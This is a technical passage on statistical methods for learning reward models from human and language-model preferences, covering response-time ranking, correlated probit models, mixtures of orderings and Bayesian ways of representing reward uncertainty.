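ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method for inferring strong preferences from fast answers, groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks each group from the fastest answer to the slowest. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons higher in the ranking. It uses rankings rather than converting seconds into rewards because some annotators are slower than others and some questions take longer to read.

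Each comparison gets a score equal to the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The comparisons are ranked from fastest to slowest answer, with a dummy entry of score 0 at the bottom. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, fills the ranking from the top, applying a softmax to the remaining scores at each step. If two comparisons have scores of 1.7 and 0.5, the observed ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42 if the judge answered the first faster, and 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 if the judge answered the second faster. In the second case, training narrows the difference between the two scores. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so answers without a recorded time can stay in the data as groups of one.

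In simulations with 50 comparisons, using response times raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8% when choices followed Bradley–Terry. Accuracy rose less, from 76.3% to 77.7%, when choices followed a drift-diffusion model, in which a judge accumulates noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a limit. Overall, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times, accuracy fell to about 67%, so uninformative times can substantially reduce accuracy.

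The real response times in MultiPref were uninformative. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which took extra time. Ranking comparisons by how far four annotators agreed worked better, improving accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry and matching Bradley–Terry's final result with about 30% fewer comparisons. But measuring agreement requires extra annotation if a project would otherwise collect only one vote per comparison.

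Even perfect response times would not change what is identifiable under Bradley–Terry, as Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge. Like votes, the rankings based on response times depend only on reward gaps, and they don't link groups of options that judges never compare with each other. Unlimited votes already determine the gaps within each group, so response times only help estimate those gaps from limited data. They would add more if judges were perfectly consistent, because such judges' choices give only the order of the options, whereas a ranking of the gaps by size can, under certain conditions, determine the utilities up to a shift and a change of scale.

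A fast answer may also come from an easy comparison rather than a large reward gap. A judge can quickly choose between a response and a copy with one typo, because nothing else differs. Response times would then have the same weakness as win rates.

### What each type of data provides

The table assumes normal noise, except where it mentions Bradley–Terry.

| Data | What it identifies | Cost | Main assumption |
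|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairwise votes | Order of the means; also relative distances if the noise is independent with equal variances | Two responses to read per vote | For distances, the noise model is right |
| Pairwise votes and best-of-three choices | Means and covariances, after normalisation | Three responses to read per three-way choice | A third option doesn't change the utilities of the other two |
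| Linked pairwise comparisons | Means and covariances of lasting tastes, after normalisation; also the pair-specific error, with enough pairs | Several related questions per judge, and a record of who answered | Judges' tastes persist between answers |
| Two anchor labels per response | Mean and standard deviation of each response, relative to the thresholds | Labels from several judges per response, or features shared across responses | All judges use the same thresholds |
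| Anchor labels and pairwise votes | Also the covariance of two responses with different means | Both of the above, with many votes per pair | Judges use the same utilities for labels and comparisons |
| Pairwise votes with response times | Same as Bradley–Terry, possibly with fewer votes | A timer and a record of who answered | Each judge answers faster when the preference is stronger |

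## Fitting and checking a correlated probit model

Estimating means and covariances from best-of-three choices or linked comparisons involves choosing a normalisation, computing the probability of each answer and adjusting the parameters until the observed answers are likely. With many options, the covariance matrix also has to be restricted. The fitted model needs more checking than a Bradley–Terry fit, because a fitting program outputs a full covariance matrix even if the data contain no information about it.

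### Choosing a normalisation

Most software picks a reference option and works with the other options' utilities relative to it. Train and Croissant (2026) give an example in *Exercise 4* using mlogit, an R package. For 453 commuters with four ways to travel, mlogit takes the bus as the reference, estimates a 3 × 3 covariance matrix for the other modes and sets its first variance to 1. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the symmetric convention, in which the means sum to zero, each row of the covariance matrix sums to zero, and the variances sum to n.

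The same model has different parameter values under each convention. In the three-option example from earlier sections, option 1 has mean 1, options 2 and 3 have mean 0, all variances are 1, and options 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8. With option 1 as the reference, the correlation between the other two is 0.90. With option 2 as the reference, the correlation between options 1 and 3 is 0.22, although they were uncorrelated before we subtracted option 2's utility. We convert either version to the symmetric one by subtracting the average utility from each utility and rescaling. We convert back by subtracting the reference option's utility and rescaling again.

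Maximum likelihood gives the same choice probabilities under every valid normalisation, but a Bayesian fit may not. Suppose there are three options, and a modeller centres the prior on independent utility differences from the reference option, each with variance 1. The difference between the other two options then has variance 2. If all three mean utilities are equal, this model gives the reference option a 25% chance of being chosen and each of the others 37.5%, so the prior favours the other two before any data are collected. According to *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models* (2024), Burgette and Nordheim observed that Bayesian predictions can depend on the choice of reference.

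Burgette and Nordheim addressed this by fixing the sum of the variances instead of a single variance. One reason, given in *A Corrected and More Efficient Suite of MCMC Samplers* (2015), is that the prior no longer depends on the order of the rows and columns. The results also tend to lie between those from fixing each variance in turn. The symmetric convention goes further by removing the reference option, which makes it the better default for a Bayesian fit.

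### Bunch's check

A normalisation should remove exactly the directions in which the parameters can move without changing any choice probability. A normalisation with the right number of constraints can still fail, because two of them may remove the same direction. Bunch checks for this by writing the variances and covariances of the utility differences as functions of the free parameters and computing the matrix of derivatives. If the matrix has full rank, every small change in the parameters changes these variances and covariances, and the normalisation works.

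A plausible model can fail this check. Suppose commuters choose among driving alone, carpooling, the train and the bus. Each mode has its own variance, the two car modes are correlated, and so are the two public ones. That makes six covariance parameters, the right number before fixing the scale. But we can add 0.1 to both car variances and their covariance, and subtract 0.1 from both public variances and their covariance, without changing the variance of any utility difference. No choice data can therefore determine the six numbers.

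A normalisation can also pass the check and still be wrong for the data. If we assume that three options have uncorrelated noise, we have only three variances to estimate, and we can recover them from the covariance matrix of the differences. Bunch gives an example in which the differences from option 3 have variances of 1.5 and 1.2 and a covariance of −0.4. The options' variances would then have to be 1.9, 1.6 and −0.4, but a variance cannot be negative. A program that estimated the three variances directly would probably get stuck at zero for the third. Bunch therefore recommends estimating the covariance matrix of the differences first, then converting it to whichever normalisation is easiest to read.

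### Computing choice probabilities

For two options, the probability of a choice is a single value of Φ. For three, option 1 is chosen if two correlated utility differences are both positive, so the probability is the volume under a two-dimensional normal density over part of the plane. This volume generally has no closed form, though some special cases do, such as equal means, which give an arcsine formula. With n options, the integral has n − 1 dimensions.

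Drawing many sets of utilities and counting how often option 1 wins is the obvious alternative, but it works poorly inside an optimiser. A small change in a parameter usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives the optimiser no direction for improving the fit. A rare choice may also have a count of zero, which makes its log-likelihood undefined.

Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane developed a simulator, known as GHK, that avoids both problems. *6. Multinomial probit*, a guide to the mlogit package, sets out the general algorithm. Here is the algorithm for the probability that option 1 wins in the three-option example.

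1. Let D₂ and D₃ be the utilities of options 2 and 3 minus the utility of option 1. Both have mean −1 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1.8. Option 1 wins if both are negative.
2. Write the differences in terms of independent standard normal variables η₁ and η₂, using the Cholesky factor of their covariance matrix (a triangular matrix that gives the covariance matrix when multiplied by its transpose): D₂ = −1 + 1.414η₁ and D₃ = −1 + 1.273η₁ + 0.616η₂.
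3. D₂ is negative if η₁ is below 1/1.414 = 0.707, which has probability 0.760.
4. Draw η₁ from the part of the normal distribution below 0.707. To do this, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute Φ⁻¹(0.760u). If u = 0.5, then η₁ = −0.305.
5. Given this η₁, D₃ is negative if η₂ is below (1 + 1.273 × 0.305)/0.616 = 2.25, which has probability 0.988.
6. Multiply the two probabilities to get 0.751. Repeat from step 4 with new values of u, and average the results.

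With u = 0.9, the product is 0.560. The average over u = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.707, close to the exact value of 0.705. Every draw gives a positive probability, and the average changes smoothly with the parameters as long as the program reuses the same values of u. Caltech's *Notes on GHK* point out that even a single draw gives an unbiased estimate. In this example, counting would need about 30 times as many draws for the same precision. SAS's documentation cites a 1996 comparison of 13 simulators, which found GHK the most reliable.

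Three-way choices don't need a simulator. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues project the three utilities onto a plane, as in their identifiability proof, and integrate numerically over a coarse grid. GHK is more useful for larger menus, where a grid would need too many points.

### Maximum likelihood and Gibbs sampling

Maximum likelihood searches for the parameters that maximize the sum of the log probabilities of the observed answers. Searching over the Cholesky factor is convenient because any such factor gives a valid covariance matrix. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues did this with Adam, a standard gradient method, using 9,000 steps with 1,024 answers each.

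In seven seconds, *6. Multinomial probit* fits a model of whether people fish from a beach, a boat or a pier. With the beach as the reference and the first variance set to 1, two entries of the Cholesky factor remain to be estimated. The estimates are 0.55 and 0.70, with standard errors of 0.46 and 0.29. The software tests whether each entry is zero, but this doesn't test for correlated noise, because independent noise with equal variances would make the entries 0.50 and 0.87. Both values are within one standard error of the estimates, so this fit gives little evidence of correlated noise.

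Gibbs sampling is a Bayesian alternative that treats the latent utilities as additional unknowns. *Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions* (2022) reviews many versions, which alternate between two steps. Given the current parameters, the sampler draws utilities for each answer from a normal distribution restricted to values consistent with the choice. It then draws new parameters as if those utilities had been observed, which is much easier than using the choices alone.

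In the running example, 76% of judges prefer option 1 to option 2. With the parameters at their true values, the sampler draws utility differences that average 1.58 in favour of option 1 for those judges and 0.83 in favour of option 2 for the other 24%. The overall average is 0.76 × 1.58 − 0.24 × 0.83 = 1, which is the true gap between the means.

Some samplers let the scale of the utilities drift and correct it afterwards. *A Symmetric Prior for Multinomial Probit Models* (2019) suggests rescaling each draw so that its variances have a fixed sum, but favours summarising the fit by its predicted probabilities, which don't depend on the scale. It also warns against dropping the identifying restriction on location while using a standard prior, the inverse-Wishart, for the full covariance matrix, because this pushes the draws towards nearly singular matrices.

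A sampler produces a whole posterior, while an optimiser is usually faster. Neither can supply information that the answers lack.

### Restricting the covariance matrix

In RLHF each prompt–response pair is an option, so most options are new and a full covariance matrix is impossible to estimate. Even with a short list of options, the model can be hard to fit. According to SAS's *Multinomial Probit*, with more than three options the fit often converges only after further restrictions on the covariances.

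A factor model assumes that a few hidden tastes, called factors, produce all the correlation. Each judge has a value for each factor, each option has a loading on each factor that determines how much it affects the option's utility, and the remaining noise is independent across options. With two factors and 500 options, the model has 2,000 parameters (500 means, 1,000 loadings and 500 variances), compared with 125,750 for the unrestricted model. *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (2020) combines a factor model with a fixed sum of variances. Its model performed about as well as existing probit models on purchases of detergent and margarine, with six alternatives each, and was designed for many more alternatives.

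Factors also simplify the computation. Train's *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning* describes a simulator that draws the shared factors and then computes the choice probability given those values. The second step is easy because the remaining noise is independent once the factors are known.

A separate loading for each option can't be estimated for a response that nobody has judged, so the model has to compute loadings for new responses from features, such as length or an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text). Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried embeddings of film descriptions on six versions of the MovieLens and Netflix data. In all six, the best-of-three probit and the logistic model had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point. Chatbots require computing loadings from features,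 but these results don't show that doing so improves predictions.

Restrictions also change what pairwise votes can identify. The theorem that pairs cannot determine the covariance applies to unrestricted matrices. A model with few features may be identifiable from pairs because the restriction supplies the missing information. Suppose each extra page adds 1 to a response's mean utility, judges' tastes for length have variance 1, and the other noise in each difference also has variance 1. A response one page longer than a short baseline beats it 76% of the time, and one three pages longer beats it 83% of the time.

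The same two win rates could come from judges with identical tastes who see little value in the second and third extra pages. With a noise variance of 1, the rewards for the longer responses would be 0.71 and 0.95 above the baseline. Votes between the two longer responses would show which explanation is right, because the longest wins 81% of them if tastes vary and 60% if the reward levels off. A dataset that always compares new responses with the same short baseline can't distinguish these explanations.

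### Checking the fit

The easiest check is to refit the model from several starting points and compare the ratios of the variances of the utility differences. The raw entries of the covariance matrix are hard to compare unless every fit uses the same normalisation. If two fits have the same likelihood but different ratios, the data do not determine those ratios. Agreement between fits is weaker evidence that the data do determine them, especially if every fit starts from nearly independent noise.

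A stronger check is to simulate answers from a model with known parameters, using the same questions and number of answers as the real study, and then fit the simulated data. If the fit misses a known correlation of 0.8 by 0.5, the corresponding estimate from the real study is not worth reporting. The check also reveals faulty normalisations and programming errors.

Neither check can show that real judges follow the model, so the last step is to predict held-out three-way choices, ideally including triples that no one answered in the training data. Accuracy is a poor measure of these predictions because it ignores the predicted probabilities. In the running example, option 1 wins 63.4% of three-way choices if options 2 and 3 are uncorrelated and 70.5% if their correlation is 0.8. Both models predict option 1 every time, so their accuracy is the same. Log-likelihood uses the difference between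 the two percentages, and about 180 choices are enough to make that difference two standard errors.

### Results on simulated preferences

In their main tests, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. The table gives median accuracy on data simulated from probit models.

| Means | Noise | Logistic | Probit, pairs | Probit, best-of-three |
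|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Independent, equal variances | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | Independent, random variances | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | Random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Equal | Covariances of 1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Random | Independent, equal variances | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Random | Independent, random variances | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| Random | Random covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |
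| Random | Covariances of 1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |

When the means are equal, popularity is uninformative, so a model can beat 50% only by learning which tastes go together. Of the three models, only the best-of-three probit does this. With equal means and random covariances, the middle half of the pairwise probit's results ranged from 47% to 55%, while the best-of-three results all rounded to 67%.

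This is because the matrices fitted to best-of-three data recovered the true pattern of correlations, whereas those fitted to pairs had spurious correlations and depended on the starting values. Best-of-three data are not always needed for prediction, though. When the means differed and the covariances were all 1 or −1, the pairwise probit also reached 95%. When the noise was independent with random variances, the logistic model did best, probably because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

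### Results on sushi, jokes and films

On real data, the best-of-three probit was more accurate than the pairwise probit in all 16 variants, by one to five percentage points. It tied with the logistic model in 14 variants, was one point worse in one version of MovieLens, and was two points better on sushi A, where its accuracy was 68%. Sushi A is the only one of these datasets where every person ranked every item.

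Counting how often each pattern of preferences occurred among the training users also gave 68% on sushi A. The probit may therefore predict nearly as well as this task allows, so a more flexible model might not do better. But the evidence for modeling correlation is limited if the goal is to make single predictions.

In a second experiment, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues limited the training data to three observations per person. The best-of-three probit did no better than the logistic model in any of ten variants and did worse in six. On sushi A, its accuracy was 62%, against 64% for the logistic model. The probit likely performed poorly because there were too few answers to estimate the covariances well. Annotators of chatbot responses also tend to give few overlapping answers, so a team should run this comparison on its own data before adopting the more complex probit.

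### Choosing a two-item menu

The models differ more when the task is to choose a menu, as in the sushi example in the section on noise models. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues looked for the menu that maximises the average utility people get from their favourite item on it. The best single item was fatty tuna under every model. The best pair was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna under the logistic model, sea urchin and tuna under the best-of-three probit, and eel and fatty tuna under the pairwise probit. It is unclear which tuna the best-of-three pair includes, because the paper uses the Japanese name for ordinary tuna but translates it as fatty tuna.

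A made-up example shows how correlation changes the choice. A, B and C have means of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 and unit variances. A and B appeal to the same people and have a correlation of 0.8, while A and C have a correlation of −0.4.

| Menu | Average utility of the favourite, assuming independence | With the true correlations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| A and C | 1.28 | 1.38 |

A model that assumes independence chooses A and B because it overestimates how often someone who dislikes A will like B. C has a much lower mean, but it is more useful to the people who dislike A. This comparison doesn't depend on the normalisation, because adding a shared random term to all the utilities changes the average for every menu by the same amount.

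The probit's two-item and three-item menus both included more people's favourites than the logistic model's. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues acknowledge that they maximised a slightly different quantity, since losing one's favourite matters little if the second choice is almost as good. Including more favourites is still the clearest practical benefit in their experiments. A developer choosing several chatbot responses to show users at once faces the same problem as the sushi restaurant.

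### Mixtures of orderings

Mixture models are the main alternative explanation for preferences that a single set of rewards with independent noise can't fit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair in four lists of 50 items. The lists covered jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, city populations and isotope half-lives. The researchers varied the wording and presentation order, and fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each component has its own scores and probability of answering at random.

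The first test was whether a single ordering could explain the answers. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then under independent noise with equal variances, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. The models' answers violated this condition more than chance would explain, even when the prompt and order were held fixed.

Chawla and colleagues describe the condition as one that all random utility models satisfy, but it holds only when every option has the same noise distribution and the noise is independent. For example, if options A, B and C have means of 1.2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, then A beats B 53% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. Failing the test therefore rules out Bradley–Terry and Case V, but not Case III or the correlated probit. Majority cycles are stronger evidence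 because no probit model allows them. In one such cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues tested prediction by holding out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the runaway-car dilemmas. They didn't compare the mixture with a correlated probit, and they acknowledge that their data cannot separate correlated noise from multiple orderings without a model of the covariances. Best-of-three questions would be a better test, because researchers could then compare how well the two fitted models predict choices that neither was fitted to.

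The components need not represent values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked cities by population, Denver came third in two components and 41st in the main one. Population is a matter of fact, so Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A component in the moral dilemmas could also reflect a consistent mistake, such as misreading one kind of description.

In simulations by Chawla and colleagues, the estimated scores were almost perfect when there was one true component. With five, the correlation between estimated and true scores fell to 0.95, most of the errors were in the smaller components, and the fit underestimated the rate of random answers. Recovery was also poor when random answers dominated, or when there were many components with similar scores. They conclude that the method is reliable up to four components, but they simulated only one, two, three and five.

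These failures affect how to read the main results. The study measures the effective number of components, which is lower than the actual number if some have little weight. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway-car dilemmas, this number was 4.89 (95% interval 4.86 to 4.91). The model allows at most five components, so the limit may have affected the estimate. Four of the 29 fits had an effective number above 4, and four others had convergence problems. The interval is reliable only if the model is correct and the sampler has explored all the plausible solutions. The results are stronger evidence that one Bradley–Terry ordering is too few than that DeepSeek has five.

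### Which utilities pairs can support

*Utility Engineering*, a prominent paper by Mazeika and colleagues, fits a Gaussian utility model only to pairwise comparisons. It uses Thurstone's Case III, which assumes that the noise in different outcomes' utilities is uncorrelated. Its findings about which outcomes a language model ranks above others don't depend on that assumption, because pairwise comparisons identify the order of the mean utilities under any normal noise.

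The variances and the distances between the means do depend on it. If the assumption is wrong, the fitted variances can be misleading. In the running example, if we knew the variances of all three utility differences, Case III would reproduce them exactly by giving option 1 a variance of 1.8 and options 2 and 3 a variance of 0.2 each. The language model's valuation of option 1 would then seem to have nine times the variance of its valuation of either other option, when in fact all three variances are 1 and options 2 and 3 are near-duplicates.

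This fit would also predict every held-out pair as well as the true model. High accuracy on pairs is therefore evidence for the predicted win rates, but not for interpreting each variance as uncertainty about one outcome. Language models can answer best-of-three questions as easily as pairs, so a follow-up study could use such questions to estimate the correlations instead of assuming they are zero.

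## Representing uncertainty over the reward function

A maximum likelihood fit produces one reward function, although many others usually fit the votes almost as well. Bayes' rule gives each of them a probability. This calculation is short for a reward function with a few weights, but a language model requires approximations, which differ in how much computation they require and in whether they measure estimation uncertainty or utility variance.

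### Bayes' rule for a linear reward

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x) = w·x, and votes follow Bradley–Terry. Let d be the winner's features minus the loser's. The vote then has probability σ(w·d), where σ is the logistic function. Give each weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of every vote, so up to a constant

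−log posterior(w) = ½λ|w|² − Σ log σ(w·dᵢ).

No standard distribution has this form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak.

1. Find the weights that minimise the expression. This is an ordinary fit with a penalty on large weights.
2. Expand the expression to second order around the minimum. The slope there is zero, so only a constant and a quadratic term remain, and a quadratic negative log density belongs to a normal distribution.
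3. Compute the curvature. The second derivative of −log σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), or p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the vote. Because m = w·d, differentiating with respect to the weights adds the outer product ddᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of entries in d. The prior adds λ.

The precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, is therefore

H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

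Each vote adds precision only along the difference between the two options' features. It adds the most when the options are evenly matched, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, and much less when the model predicts the vote with 95% probability, where p(1 − p) is about 0.05.

For example, let the two features be whether a response cites sources and whether it gives an example, with a prior variance of 1 on each weight. In each of 100 comparisons, only one response cites sources and the two responses match on the second feature. The votes split almost evenly. The precision of the first weight rises from 1 to 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, so its variance falls to 0.04. The variance of the second weight is still 1.

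The second posterior variance, 1, is just the prior variance. If we start with a prior variance of 100 instead, the first posterior variance is still 0.04 and the second is 100. Refitting with a wider prior is therefore an easy way to find out which parts of a posterior come from the data.

The problem is harder to notice when the unidentified direction is a combination of weights. Suppose that in all 100 comparisons one response both cites sources and gives an example, while the other does neither. These votes determine only the sum of the weights, whose variance falls from 2 to 0.04. The variance of their difference stays at its prior value of 2. But the posterior variance of each weight falls to 0.51, which makes the votes look informative about both. Only the strongly negative covariance between the weights shows that their difference is still unidentified.

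The Laplace approximation can be accurate even with few votes. In the earlier case, an answer wins all ten of its votes, so no finite gap fits best. With a standard normal prior on the gap, the approximation has a mean of 1.63 and a standard deviation of 0.65, while the exact posterior, computed by numerical integration, has a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.66.

### Gaussian processes

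*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) places the prior on the rewards instead of on weights. In its simplest version, the prior covariance of two options' rewards is exp(−κD²/2), where D is the distance between their features. With κ = 1, two options 0.5 apart have a prior correlation of 0.88, and two options 3 apart have a correlation of 0.01. A vote on one option therefore changes the estimates for similar options too, while an option unlike anything the judges have seen keeps its prior mean and variance.

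This covariance matrix describes our uncertainty about the mean rewards and shrinks with more votes, whereas the one in the correlated probit model describes how judges' utilities vary together. Chu and Ghahramani assume independent noise with the same variance for all options, as in Thurstone's Case V.

Both kinds of uncertainty appear in their formula for a new vote. If m(A) and m(B) are the posterior means, v(A) and v(B) the posterior variances, c the posterior covariance and σ² the noise variance, then

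P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(2σ² + v(A) + v(B) − 2c) ).

In the denominator, 2σ² is utility variance and the rest is estimation uncertainty. With correlated noise, the variance of the difference between the two options' noise terms would replace 2σ².

We therefore can't tell from a predicted probability which kind of uncertainty produced it. Suppose the gap between the means is 1. In one model, noise and estimation uncertainty each contribute a variance of 2, so the denominator is 2 and the probability is 0.69. A second model with a noise variance of 4 in the difference and no estimation uncertainty also gives 0.69. But if further votes confirm the gap of 1, the first model's prediction rises towards 0.76, while the second model's stays at 0.69.

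The method's main weakness is that its computation time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, so doubling the options makes the calculation take eight times as long. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used a Gaussian process as a baseline for optimising a test function from comparisons. With ten inputs, it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their neural method completed all 4,000. Gaussian processes are still a good choice for a few hundred options with well-chosen features. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends them to options too similar for a judge to tell apart and to judges with several conflicting utilities.

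### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A posterior over rewards can also come from watching what someone does. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes that an expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)). Q is the total future reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. If α = 1 and the expert has two actions, with Q values of 1 and 0, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time. For two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so taking an action is like stating a preference for it over the alternative.

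Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state problem in which the same behaviour could come from a large reward in any of three states. The posterior in such problems usually has several peaks, and a method that returns only the highest peak represents it badly. They showed that a well-known earlier algorithm returns only the highest peak, under a prior that favours rewards near zero. A Laplace approximation would have the same weakness, since it describes only one peak.

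They therefore sampled from the posterior with a random walk over reward functions. Whenever a step changes the optimal behaviour, the algorithm has to update its solution to the planning problem, so the method takes a lot of computation on large tasks. On a problem with 16 states, the samples closely matched the true distribution.

The spread of these samples measures estimation uncertainty, while α models the expert's mistakes. As with votes, the scale of the rewards is a convention, because doubling every reward and halving α does not change the probability of any action.

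### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights and sometimes in the sample of votes used for training. Ensembles are the most common way to represent reward uncertainty in RLHF. The standard deviation of the members' scores measures estimation uncertainty. If judges are evenly divided over a pair and there are plenty of votes, the members should agree on a predicted win rate near 50%.

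Training and running K full models takes K times as much compute as one, so most ensembles are small, and small ensembles estimate the spread of scores poorly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for normally distributed scores. That is 71% for five members and 32% for twenty, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Some ensembles use less compute by sharing one language model and giving each member its own small output network (a "head"). Twenty members are then practical, but they all depend on the same features.

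A larger ensemble doesn't help when all its members are wrong in the same way. If annotators tend to favour long answers, every member learns to favour them too, so close agreement on the score of a long, bad answer is not evidence that the score is right. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensemble members shared failures.

The ensemble's spread is also not strictly a posterior. In a direction that the votes don't identify, members differ only because they started from different random weights. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* can include a penalty that keeps each member near its starting point, which preserves these differences. The starting weights then act as draws from a prior, but that prior's width depends on a software default.

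### Laplace on the last layer

The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would need 10¹⁸ entries. Cercola and colleagues avoid this by applying the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their language model experiment, so H has about 262,000 entries. If z is the list of features that the frozen network computes for a response, the posterior variance of that response's reward is zᵀH⁻¹z, which is quick to compute. Other researchers apply the approximation to a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that adjusts the whole network. This takes more computation but includes some uncertainty about the features.

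*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, contrasts these methods, which put a distribution on the weights, with methods whose output is a distribution. Only the first kind measures the model's own uncertainty, and a last-layer posterior does so assuming the features are right.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose two responses differ only in a date, which is wrong in one of them, and the network computes the same features for both. The feature difference is zero, so the posterior variance of the reward difference is also zero. Whatever the prior on the last layer, the posterior then assigns probability 1 to the two responses being equally good.

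### Heads that predict a spread

A mean-and-variance head, like the one Fang and colleagues trained with anchor labels, gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, which represents utility variance. The head has no separate output for how well the data determine the mean, and a response unlike anything in the training data can still receive a small standard deviation.

An even split in preferences is compatible with any variances, so it can't be used to learn them in training. If m is the difference between the means and s is the standard deviation of the utility difference, the slope of log Φ(m/s) with respect to s is proportional to −m. When m is zero, the slope is zero and the comparison gives no gradient for s. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) notes this about its reward model for diffusion models, which generate images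 by removing noise step by step.

But when the model ranks a pair wrongly, raising s always improves the fit. A network can therefore reduce its loss by inflating the standard deviation instead of correcting the means. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards* adds one term to the loss to discourage this and another that requires a minimum gap between the means.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train on numerical scores instead of votes. The model's head predicts several quantiles of the score a response would receive. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for every point the prediction is too low and 0.1 for every point it is too high, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of scores fall below. They then use held-out scores to decide how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must include, a technique called conformal prediction.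 For 90% coverage with 999 held-out scores, they find how many bands are needed to cover each score and use the 900th smallest number.

A new score from the same source then falls inside its interval at least 90% of the time on average, even if the quantiles are inaccurate. The interval's width combines utility variance with the model's errors without separating them. The guarantee also requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's responses, so intervals that covered 90% of scores before training may cover far fewer afterwards.

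### Variational reward models

Variational inference approximates the posterior by adjusting the parameters of a convenient family of distributions. The loss is the average misfit to the votes plus a penalty for departing from the prior. Two reward models from 2026 use this approach with language models.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of factor strengths. Each response has its own non-negative strengths, and all responses share one set of non-negative weights. If a response has strengths 2, 0 and 1 and the weights are 0.5, 3 and 0, its reward is 1. The third factor has no effect because its weight is zero, and the model can learn to ignore a misleading feature such as length in the same way. All the strengths and weights have distributions instead of fixed values. The extra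 network is small, so the method needs about as much compute as a single reward model.

A version with two billion parameters, trained on 40,000 comparisons, scored 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for Bradley–Terry and 65.2% for an ensemble. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

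Duan and colleagues describe the spread in the response factors as aleatoric and the spread in the shared weights as epistemic, which would make theirs a model of both kinds of uncertainty. The accuracy gains don't test this description. Their recommended penalty weight also probably makes the distributions over the response factors much too narrow, though it may help accuracy. For a given mean reward, a spread of zero fits the votes best, so only the penalty keeps the distributions wide. Standard variational inference gives the penalty on each response's factors a weight of 1, whereas Duan and colleagues recommend 0.00001.

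The other model, from *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), takes up to 64 example comparisons as input before scoring a new pair. Users can change whose preferences the model applies by changing the examples, without retraining. The model outputs a Beta distribution over the win rate, with a mean and a concentration. The concentration acts like a number of votes. With a mean of 0.8, raising the concentration from 5 to 50 lowers the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.06.

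The mean responds to the examples as intended. Accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as a conventional reward model's 70.2%. Hong and colleagues also reversed a fraction of the examples and measured what fraction of the model's choices followed the reversed preference. With 64 examples, the two fractions differed by 0.08 on average.

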